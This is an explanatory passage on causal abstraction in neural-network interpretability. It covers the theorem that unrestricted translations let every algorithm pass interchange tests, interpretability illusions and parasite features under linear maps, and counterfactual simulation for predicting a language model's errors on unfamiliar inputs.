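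We can re-describe the code with four variables, (B1, B2, A1, A3), where B1 and B2 again stand for whether the first and second pairs match. This re-description is reversible, and therefore a translation, because A1 and B1 together determine A2, and A3 and B2 together determine A4. To swap B1, we translate the codes of the base and the source, copy B1 from the source to the base, and translate the result back into a code.

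The rival circuit compares A1 with A3 to get R1, and A2 with A4 to get R2. The tuple (R1, R2, A1, A2) is also a reversible description of the code. Here is one swap under each description, with (1,1,1,0) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source.

| | Equality circuit | Rival circuit |
|---|---|---|
| New variables | B1, B2, A1, A3 | R1, R2, A1, A2 |
| Base, code 14 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Source, code 8 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
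| Base after the swap | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Input with this description | (1,0,1,0), code 10 | (1,1,0,0), code 12 |
| Network's output | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit's answer | 1 | 1 |

The other swaps work too. Every combination of values for the four new variables belongs to one of the 16 inputs. The table returns 1 for an input exactly when B1 equals B2, or equivalently when R1 equals R2. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100% for both circuits. The full consistency equation also holds, so the table implements both circuits if we permit these translations.

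For some algorithms, we also need numbers that aren't among the 16 codes, such as 7.3. Suppose an algorithm compares the first pair twice, storing the results in variables P and Q, and answers "not alike" whenever P and Q disagree. They never disagree on an ordinary run, so this algorithm also solves the task. But they may disagree if we swap P alone, and none of the codes stands for that combination. If the output unit returns 0 for some range of unused numbers, we can let those numbers stand for the combinations in which P and Q disagree, and the swaps succeed again.

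### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues generalise this trick to networks of any size, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. The proof also relies on this for the activations that follow a swap.
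3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, there is some setting of the layer's activations from which the rest of the network gives that answer without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a unit of its own, in layers that respect the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the right answer on every ordinary run.

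Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction-under-translation of the network. The translation applies only to the hidden layers, one layer at a time, so the inputs and outputs keep their usual meanings. The theorem covers only interventions that use values produced by some input or by an earlier swap.

The second assumption is the most interesting, since ReLU units often erase differences between inputs. In the thirteen-unit equality network, the 16 inputs produce only nine activation patterns in the first hidden layer and four in the second. No translation of the hidden layers can restore the lost differences, so the network doesn't implement the rival circuit. The lookup table keeps all its inputs distinct, so the rival circuit remains possible there.

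Large networks may be more like the table. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, produces different activations for different inputs with probability 1 if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models because their vocabulary may be too large for every word to be a possible output, but earlier research suggests that this is rare in practice.

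"Every algorithm" means every algorithm that computes the function the network computes. A network that adds doesn't implement an algorithm for sorting.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs a translation for each layer, starting from the input:

1. Assign one coordinate of the translated layer to each variable of the algorithm that belongs there, and leave at least one coordinate spare.
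2. List every pattern of activations that the layer can have, on any input and after any permitted swaps in earlier layers. This list is countable.
3. Choose a translation that gives each pattern on the list a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate is then a serial number for the whole run up to that point. The run determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so some map takes the serial numbers to those values.
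4. A swap in this layer combines serial numbers from different runs. For each new combination, work out what the algorithm would answer, and find an unused pattern of activations from which the network gives that answer. Let the combination stand for that pattern.
5. Extend the translation to the remaining patterns so that it is reversible, and go on to the next layer. The spare coordinate, which no swap touches, preserves the record of the base run.

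An unused pattern is always available for step 4. By the third assumption, at least one pattern leads to the required answer. Because a network's output changes smoothly, all patterns close enough to that one lead to the same answer. Some of these must be unused, since there are uncountably many of them and only countably many patterns are already in use.

In this construction, the algorithm's steps happen in the translation rather than in the network. Step 4 computes the algorithm's answer and then picks activations that produce it. The network contributes only a separate activation pattern for each input and some way to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of *overfitting*, which means fitting the particular cases instead of a general pattern.

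### Experiments on the equality task

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with increasingly complex translations. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units, and each object was a list of four random numbers. They tested the units without any translation, then the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses, and finally *reversible neural networks*, whose outputs determine their inputs. They trained each translation on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 others.

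With rotations as the translation, IIA for the algorithms with equality relations followed the familiar pattern of being high in the early layers and much lower in the third. With a ten-layer reversible network as the translation, it was close to perfect in every layer. So a researcher who used rotations would conclude that the two relations are easy to separate early in the network and hard to separate later, while one who used the more powerful translation would see no difference between layers.

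Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. With the most complex translation, IIA in the first layer was still above 80%. Every object in the test was a new list of random numbers, so the translation can't simply have memorised inputs. It was a reversible network with many layers, which can compute a good deal by itself, and it had presumably learned to compare the objects. Simpler translations did better as the networks' training went on.

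Sutter and colleagues then did an experiment on networks whose algorithms they knew in advance. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in pair 2 and in at least one other pair. One algorithm, And-Or-And, first computes "pairs 1 and 2 match" and "pairs 2 and 3 match", then checks whether either is true. Another, And-Or, first computes "pair 2 matches" and "pair 1 or pair 3 matches", then checks whether both are true. They trained a separate network to follow each algorithm by adjusting its weights until swaps of certain units had the effects that the algorithm predicts.

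Without a translation, or with a rotation as the translation, each network scored perfectly for its own algorithm in the layer the researchers had trained. The And-Or-And network scored about 0.75 for And-Or, and the And-Or network about 0.65 for And-Or-And. With a reversible network, which is a more powerful translation, both networks scored perfectly or almost perfectly for both algorithms, which hid the difference the researchers had trained into them.

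### Experiments on language models

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The task is to continue a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It returns the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

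Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, swapping half of the translated coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but when the translation was a reversible network, IIA reached 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. After training, IIA was lower for the two smaller models, possibly because their activations become too similar late in training for a translation to separate them easily.

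The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the model could do the task. A four-layer translation did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. By then the model may have learned which words are common but not yet how to use the context. Translations with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Simpler translations were thus enough as training went on, which is some evidence that the model was coming to encode the order of the names more simply.

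Another test suggests that the result for the random model depended on memorised names. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on new names, they still found a perfect translation for the fully trained version, but could no longer find one that worked for the random version. The trained model therefore had something the random one lacked, although both had scored 100% in the original test.

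### How a network that fails the task can pass the test

These results seem to go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. This is possible because IIA in these experiments counts only runs with a swap, while the full consistency equation also covers runs without any intervention. On a run without an intervention, translating the activations and translating them back changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer, and the equation fails if that answer is wrong. On a run with a swap, the translation can produce a different pattern of activations that happens to give the right answer.

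A change to the lookup table illustrates this. The hidden unit H stays the same, but the output is now 1 if H is below 7.5 and 0 otherwise. The output therefore indicates only whether X1 is 0, and it is correct for the equality task on 8 of the 16 inputs, which is chance level. If the proposed algorithm has B1 as its only intermediate variable, H can be re-described as two serial numbers, b for the base and s for the source of B1, which are equal on every ordinary run.

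There are 256 combinations of base and source. In 240 of them, the two inputs differ, so b and s also differ after the swap. No ordinary run produces such a pair, so we can let it stand for any unused value of H. We choose a value below 7.5 if the algorithm's answer is 1 and a value above 7.5 if it is 0. All 240 swaps then succeed. In the other 16, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing, and the network, which does no better than chance, is right in 8. IIA is therefore 248 out of 256, or 97%.

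With millions of possible inputs, the base and the source would rarely be the same, so IIA could be arbitrarily close to 100%. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy exposes this failure, but it doesn't help with a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

### Were the translations hard to learn?

Geiger and colleagues describe the results differently. They write that finding the necessary interventionals was "strikingly difficult" and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is hard to reconcile with scores of 80 to 100%, which came from such networks.

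They probably mean the algorithm that stores the first object and does all its comparisons at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50% in the equality experiment, whatever the translation. Sutter and colleagues investigated this case because it seemed to contradict their theorem. The translation scored no higher than 55% even on the interventions used to train it, but when they trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it scored above 99% on those. They conclude that a suitable translation exists but was too complicated for their reversible network to represent.

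Their measurements of the hidden layers help to explain this. The trained network gives different inputs different activations, but the differences are sometimes very small. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equality relations had activations about 0.0003 apart, whereas the closest inputs that disagreed on at least one relation were about 0.015 apart. A translation that has to recover the identity of an object must therefore magnify some very small differences, while one that only has to recover the relations can rely on differences about 45 times as large.

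So Geiger and colleagues' description fits this algorithm but not the others. Learning a translation was also sometimes difficult in the experiments with language models. In one case the translation made almost no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly. For one of five training runs of the largest model, the researchers found no good translation even though the model had learned the task. Still, this difficulty is weak protection against triviality, because it varies with the algorithm and the training method and isn't part of the definition of implementation.

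### Several algorithms for one network

The problem can also arise with translations simple enough to use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could pass in different subspaces of the network's activations.

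This is a weaker conclusion than the theorem's, because it covers several algorithms rather than all of them. But it shows that a researcher who finds an algorithm that passes can't assume it is the only one, even in a tiny network. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria rather than a single test.

Having more than one correct algorithm isn't always a problem. A network that implements the equality circuit also implements the simpler circuit without B2, which is an abstraction of it. Reporting both describes one process at two levels of detail. But neither the equality circuit nor its rival is an abstraction of the other, and psychologists would normally treat these two as competing explanations of how a child reaches her answers.

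### Is the result harmless?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that if explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would have happened otherwise, then there is nothing wrong with implementation under an arbitrary translation, because the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every operation that sets its variables. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm, at least in principle.

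They compare the theorem with results that other researchers have welcomed, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results infer an internal structure from successful behaviour alone, without restricting how that structure maps onto the agent's actual states. On this view, the theorem likewise makes precise the sense in which a network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

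The recipe requires the user to already know what the algorithm would answer. In the thirteen-unit network, she can copy the activations of H1 and H2 from another run, and the remaining units will compute the verdict. In the theorem's construction, she has to compute the verdict herself to choose the activations, so she controls the network but learns little about how it works.

The theorem also rules out Chalmers's defence that trivial implementations are harmless as long as few systems implement any given complex computation. With unrestricted translations, every sufficiently large network that solves the task and keeps its inputs distinguishable implements every algorithm for that task, however complex. Saying that such a network implements the equality circuit therefore tells us nothing more than that it gives the right answers.

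Geiger and colleagues consider tightening the definition by requiring the vehicles either to be natural in some metaphysical sense or to have content that doesn't come from their causal role alone. They object that either requirement would have to depend on something beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation. They would rather say that many true implementation claims explain little.

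### Abstraction needs an assumption about encoding

Sutter and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers might assume that single units carry the variables, or that linear subspaces do. The dilemma in the paper's title is that if researchers allow any non-linear encoding, every algorithm passes the test, but if they don't, they may miss variables that a network does encode non-linearly.

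A similar dispute arose earlier over *probes*, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may find a property that the network never uses, or memorise the examples. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Interventions were supposed to do better because they test whether the network uses the information. Sutter and colleagues show that interventions have the same problem if the translation is powerful enough.

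The assumption is hard to choose because the obvious way to test it is circular. Researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how a network encodes a variable, but the result depends on which encodings they allow. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing more and less powerful translations. On the language task, the eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This inclines them to think the encoding is linear in this case, but they admit they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They advise researchers to choose the assumption case by case.

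Both sides accept the theorem, and both think that a useful explanation needs more than the existence of some reversible map. They disagree about whether the definition of "implements" should itself exclude the lookup table. On either view, a claim that specifies which translations it allows can still be informative, because it can be false. For example, "some rotation of this layer separates the two equality relations" seems to have been false of the third layer in Sutter and colleagues' equality experiment.

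## Does allowing only linear translations solve the problem?

If allowing every reversible translation lets every algorithm pass, the obvious response is to allow fewer. Most researchers already use only *linear* maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is stricter and uses only rotations.

Allowing only linear translations rules out two troublesome cases from earlier sections. The lookup table stores its whole input as one number in a single unit. A linear map can only rescale that number, so it can't split it into one coordinate for B1 and another for B2. The translation for M*, the circuit that skips a comparison, sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 if they differ. No linear map does this, even with a constant added, because a map that gives 1 for (0,0) and 0 for both (1,0) and (0,1) must give −1 for (1,1), where B2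 should be 1. The network that stores its inputs rotated by 20 degrees still implements its algorithm, as it should.

### Are variables encoded linearly?

There is good reason to expect linear encoding, because units compute weighted sums and a single unit can therefore pick out a variable in one step if the variable lies along one direction. According to Geiger and colleagues, neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb: if a linear map can extract information from one brain area, other areas can probably use it easily. But some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others find them needlessly restrictive.

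Linear maps have also worked in practice. Researchers have used them to find variables in language models, including ones for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and the truth of statements. But these studies assumed that the variables would be linear, so they could hardly have found any that weren't.

Csordás and colleagues published a counterexample in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. As Geiger and colleagues describe the result, the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, then added these vectors together. With made-up numbers, the list "a, b, a" might be stored as 1 in a's direction, 0.1 in b's direction and another 0.01 in a's direction. The total along a's direction is 1.01, and its two 1s record that a is the first and third symbol. No linear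 map can give the first and third symbols separate coordinates, because they lie on the same line. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion" representations.

In other cases the answer is less clear, because an encoding can be linear for one choice of variable and non-linear for another. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network trained on the board game Othello encoded the colour of the piece on each square non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear encoding in the same kind of network by testing whether each piece belonged to the player about to move.

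Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about words, since both papers cite Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. A circle is curved, but it lies in a plane, and DAS can swap both coordinates of a plane at once, so this example, unlike the onion, doesn't require a non-linear translation.

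### A swap that works through unused directions

Restricting translations to linear maps may therefore miss some variables. More seriously, it doesn't prevent false successes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, with h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3. Only h3 carries the input to the output. Changing h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but never varies in ordinary runs.

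Take a base of 1 and a source of 5:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with h3 from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, with only h1 + h2 from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row we rotate the first two units, so that one coordinate is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, and swap only the sum. The sum rises from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, which makes h2 equal to 2. The output is 5, as if the swap had replaced the input. We get the same result for every base and source, even though swapping both h1 and h2 completely has no effect. The sum varies because of h1, and the swap transfers part of that variation to h2.

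Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task, as for Pythia in the previous section, was to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that certain parts of layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later layers use this signal to produce the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 hidden units, that seemed to contribute little. At least three quarters of that block's dimensions have no effect on its output, so an illusion could easily arise there.

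They used DAS to look for the signal in both places. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name after a swap. A fall of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Hidden units of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that affects later steps | 13.5% | 127.5% |
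| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't influence anything mostly eliminates the effect, and a complete swap slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. Even an MLP with random weights contains a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

### Is it an illusion?

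Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that word in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test from the second row of the table to the copying network's h3, which both sides accept as genuine. The part of h3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5, so they conclude that the test rejects even a genuine direction.

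That figure depends on the length of the vector. Swapping a coordinate requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. With the right length, the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h3 passes the test after all. (Wu and colleagues discuss rescaling in a footnote but say it makes the problem worse.) But the direction that combines h1 and h2 passes too. In a network with a single output, the effective parts of all directions lie on the same line, so this network is too simple to show whether the test works.

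Their more general argument is better. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and later weights may not respond to all of them. A direction that encodes a genuine variable can therefore include a part that later layers ignore, so such a part doesn't show that the direction is illusory. They also note that the swap in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often share one signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also report a stronger version of the pattern for factual recall, where swaps along one direction changed answers such as the city of the Eiffel Tower.

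The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024. Both sides accept that the copying network can be described in more than one way, since a rotation of its hidden units exchanges the roles of the genuine and illusory directions. In both examples, the proposed algorithm also correctly describes the network as a whole. The small network does copy its input, and GPT-2 does use the position of the repeated name. Each network therefore has the proposed variable, and the false success misleads researchers only about its location.

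Every input to the copying network produces a hidden state of the form (x, 0, x), so the state (3, 2, 1) occurs only when someone intervenes. Grant and colleagues (2025) call such states *divergent representations*. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Grant's group distinguishes harmless divergence, which stays in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, in which unnatural states change the output.

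Interchange interventions can create states that no input produces, even though they copy activations from real runs. After a rotation, each coordinate can have a value that occurs for some input while the combination occurs for none. This isn't always a fault. Setting B1 to 0 in the equality circuit while A1 equals A2 also creates a state that no ordinary run contains, and the intervention is informative for that reason. When a swap creates such a state, there is reason to look more closely at how the swap works.

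### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a false success that concerns the algorithm itself. They imagine an English language model that uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but no other part of the model uses its activation, so the model behaves exactly as before. Swapping the value along a direction halfway between the added unit and the direction that controls the verb, between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", can still change the verb from "is" to "are", although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

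The example combines two directions:

- A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property. Inputs with the property lie beyond a threshold on one side, and the rest lie beyond the opposite threshold.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. Pushing the activations far enough one way gives one answer, and pushing them far enough the other way gives another.

A *parasite feature* joins a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the network itself doesn't connect. Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov and colleagues' illusions as the special case in which later layers ignore the discriminative direction and the steering direction is dormant.

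Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three assumptions. The first two are that a steering direction exists, with some threshold s, and that a discriminative direction exists, with some threshold d. The third is that the two directions aren't parallel and that

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

Here *gap* is the shortest distance along the steering direction from any ordinary activation to a steering threshold, and *max* is the greatest distance from zero of any ordinary activation. *Spread* is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

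The proof uses a linear map to take a difference along one direction and apply it along another. A swap takes the difference between the base and source along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a number k, and moves the base by the result along the steering direction. Inputs from different classes are more than 2d apart, so the swap moves the base by more than 2dk. To reach the other answer from any starting point, 2dk must be at least max + s. Inputs of the same class differ by at most the spread, so the swap moves the base by at most spread × k, which must be less than the gap. The third assumption is that some k satisfies both requirements.

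Suppose d is 5, s is 1, the spread is 1, and ordinary activations lie between −3 and −2 along the steering direction. Then max is 3, the gap is 1, and k must be between 0.4 and 1. With k = 0.5, a swap from the other class moves the base by more than 5, which takes even a base at −3 past the threshold at 1. A swap within a class moves the base by at most 0.5, so the base never reaches −1.

Rotations must measure and move along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. The classes must be further apart, with d greater than max + s, and the spreads within a class along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. So rotations can produce parasite features too, but in fewer situations.

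### Gender and verb number, and carrying the one

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps slightly more general than rotations. They rotated all the activations, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swapped the first of these.

The first experiment tested the gender example on pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. The proposed algorithm uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, although all the subjects are singular. The richer maps gave gender a strong influence on the verb, especially in layer 4, and more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the other by about 17 with the richer maps and by 8 with rotations. In GPT2-medium, the factor was about 12 with both, so rotations may have found parasites there too.

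Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that, unlike that one, people seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. It might add the ones digits and the tens digits separately, with a variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, copying the carry variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable in a benchmark of interpretability methods, but the richer maps located it with high accuracy at layer 20.

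To test whether the model relied on the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, they removed the plane and let the model continue. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the digits are random, about 45% of such sums involve a carry, so a model that had lost information about the carry would make far more mistakes.

### The case of no intervention

The strict definition of abstraction also covers runs without an intervention, and the gender algorithm fails on these. For "The woman next to the counter", it returns "are", but the model gives "is" a higher probability. No translation can remove this mismatch, so we can reject the algorithm without restricting translations.

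The same point reveals a gap in the theorem. The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the network's answer unchanged, but that answer matches the algorithm's only if it was already right, and the three assumptions don't guarantee that. The experiment has a similar weakness. When both subjects had the same gender, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the odds of the verbs unchanged, although the algorithm predicts a plural verb for two feminine subjects.

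But a modified algorithm can pass. Suppose it records the subject's gender twice, once in the gender variable and once directly, and returns a plural verb only if the variable is feminine and the direct record is masculine. In ordinary runs the two records always match, so the verb is singular, as in the model. The result of every swap in the theorem's construction also matches this algorithm. The algorithm is strange, but changing its gender variable can still change the verb, and the strict definition doesn't exclude it.

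The carry-one algorithm needs no such modification, because both it and Llama give the right sums in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps under which swapping the carry variable changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If the number is 3, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should give 88. The corresponding algorithm adds correctly but is off by 3 whenever someone sets the carry variable to the wrong value. These swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number they tried. Since the method works equally well for nine absurd algorithms, its success with the sensible one is weak evidence that Llama carries the one.

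Passing the test with a linear map shows that an operation on the network controls its output as the algorithm predicts, for the pairs tested. Sutter and colleagues conclude that this is necessary but not sufficient for finding a variable that the network really uses.

### What ablation and geometry add

Ablation tests whether the network needs what the map found. The carry-one plane seems nearly unnecessary. The result isn't quite conclusive, because removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the plane the map found mattered slightly more than most. Networks can also compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Ablation can't test the gender feature, because the model never performs that task.

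The result of an ablation also depends on how much it removes. In the copying network, the genuine path through h3 doesn't need h1 or h2, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. Removing only the direction that combines them changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. This ablation itself creates an unnatural state and makes the illusory direction look essential. Sutter and colleagues avoided this particular mistake by removing the whole plane.

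For the geometry check, Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For carry-one, sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, while the regions where the output rose or fell by 10 lay along the other. Both clusters were in an area where the output didn't change, so moving a sum without a carry to where sums with a carry naturally lie leaves the answer the same. When they repeated the check with a real dependency, between subject number and verb number, each cluster lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

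Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the two directions are perpendicular in the parasitic cases. The position of the clusters is a more reliable sign, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions but can't move a cluster out of the region that contains it. It also suggests a simple test, swapping both coordinates of the plane instead of one. The effect should remain if the network uses the variable and disappear if the variable is a parasite, as it did in the copying network when we swapped h1 and h2 completely.

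These checks can show that a particular linear feature is spurious, but not that the network lacks the variable the feature was supposed to represent. Sutter and colleagues note that Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly, and finding it would then require the non-linear translations that the restriction excludes.

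## What makes an implementation claim explanatory as well as true?

Restricting translations to linear ones excludes the lookup table but still allows a carry variable that Llama seems not to use. Geiger and colleagues count any abstraction-under-translation as an implementation, whatever class of translations one allows. They then ask what else a good explanation needs, rather than looking for a better restriction.

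Geiger and colleagues think the consistency equation is about as much as anyone could ask for when explaining one fixed system on one fixed list of inputs. But researchers are almost never in that position. They see a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with other inputs, or after further training. Many tasks, such as summarising texts, don't even have a complete list of inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore want an explanation to predict new behaviour, and they expect it to do so only if the algorithm's vehicles are *native* to how the system works. They don't define "native" precisely.

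### New inputs and further learning

The equality circuit has a rival that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth. The two circuits always agree when there are only two kinds of object, but they disagree on (a, b, a, c). In the equality circuit neither pair matches, so it outputs "alike". In the rival, the first and third objects match but the second and fourth don't, so it outputs "not alike".

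With three kinds of object, the circuits give different outputs for 24 of the 81 possible inputs. With 100 kinds, they differ on only about 4% of inputs, because four randomly chosen objects are then usually all different, and both circuits output "alike". So a researcher who wants to tell the algorithms apart may have to choose the inputs deliberately.

Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces. If she runs the equality algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, since she only has to treat the arrows as new values of A3 and A4. If she fails, they would conclude that her B2 represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

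Two of the networks from earlier sections also give different outputs on some new inputs. Suppose we represent a third kind of object by the number 2 and give both networks the input (0,1,2,0), in which neither pair matches. In the thirteen-unit network, the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 2, so the output is ReLU(1 − 0.99·3) = 0, which correctly means "alike". This network is right on all 81 inputs. The lookup table computes 8·0 + 4·1 + 2·2 + 0 = 8, which is also the code for (1,0,0,0), so it wrongly returns "not alike". Under suitable translations, both circuits correctly describe the table on its original 16 inputs, but both mispredict its output on this new one.

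The networks also differ in what they can easily learn next. Suppose someone retrains the output unit to report only whether the second pair matches. In the thirteen-unit network, K4 is already 0 exactly when the second pair matches, so the output unit only has to copy K4. In the table, the second pair matches for codes 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 15, and learning the right entry for one code doesn't help with the others. The equality algorithm therefore helps predict what the first network can easily learn, but not what the table can. Geiger and colleagues add that such predictions also depend on how the system learns.

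Successful prediction doesn't guarantee native vehicles, though. Predictions about new inputs can support a claim about which algorithm a system runs without confirming where it runs. In the circuit M*, D2 computes the answer and D1 is idle. If D2 contained the rival algorithm, the input (a, b, a, c) would reveal it. But suppose D2 correctly compared the objects within each pair, whatever the objects were. The equality circuit would then predict M*'s answer to every new input, but a researcher who thought D1 held the result of the first comparison M* uses would still be wrong.

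### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables located by distributed alignment search (DAS) help to predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one of them, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two others. The familiar questions give prices in dollars, and the unfamiliar ones use another currency sign or contain typing errors. The study had ten unfamiliar settings in all, and the model's accuracy fell in each. The researchers aimed to predict which of its answers were wrong.

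Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, has four steps:

1. Use familiar inputs to find where the model holds a variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on the new input and record the activations there.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the output is what the algorithm predicts. The more often it is, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is right.

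For example, a model might have to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, where the variable is that name's position. If the variable is "first" for a new sentence, copying its value into any familiar sentence should make the model answer with the first name in that familiar sentence. If this often fails, the model probably hasn't computed the position properly for the new sentence.

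Huang and colleagues compared this with two older methods: the model's confidence in its answer, and probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best of four versions) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
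|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings, and on average it scored 13.84% better than earlier methods. The probe did better on familiar PriceTag questions (0.955 against 0.907), but its score fell sharply when the currency changed.

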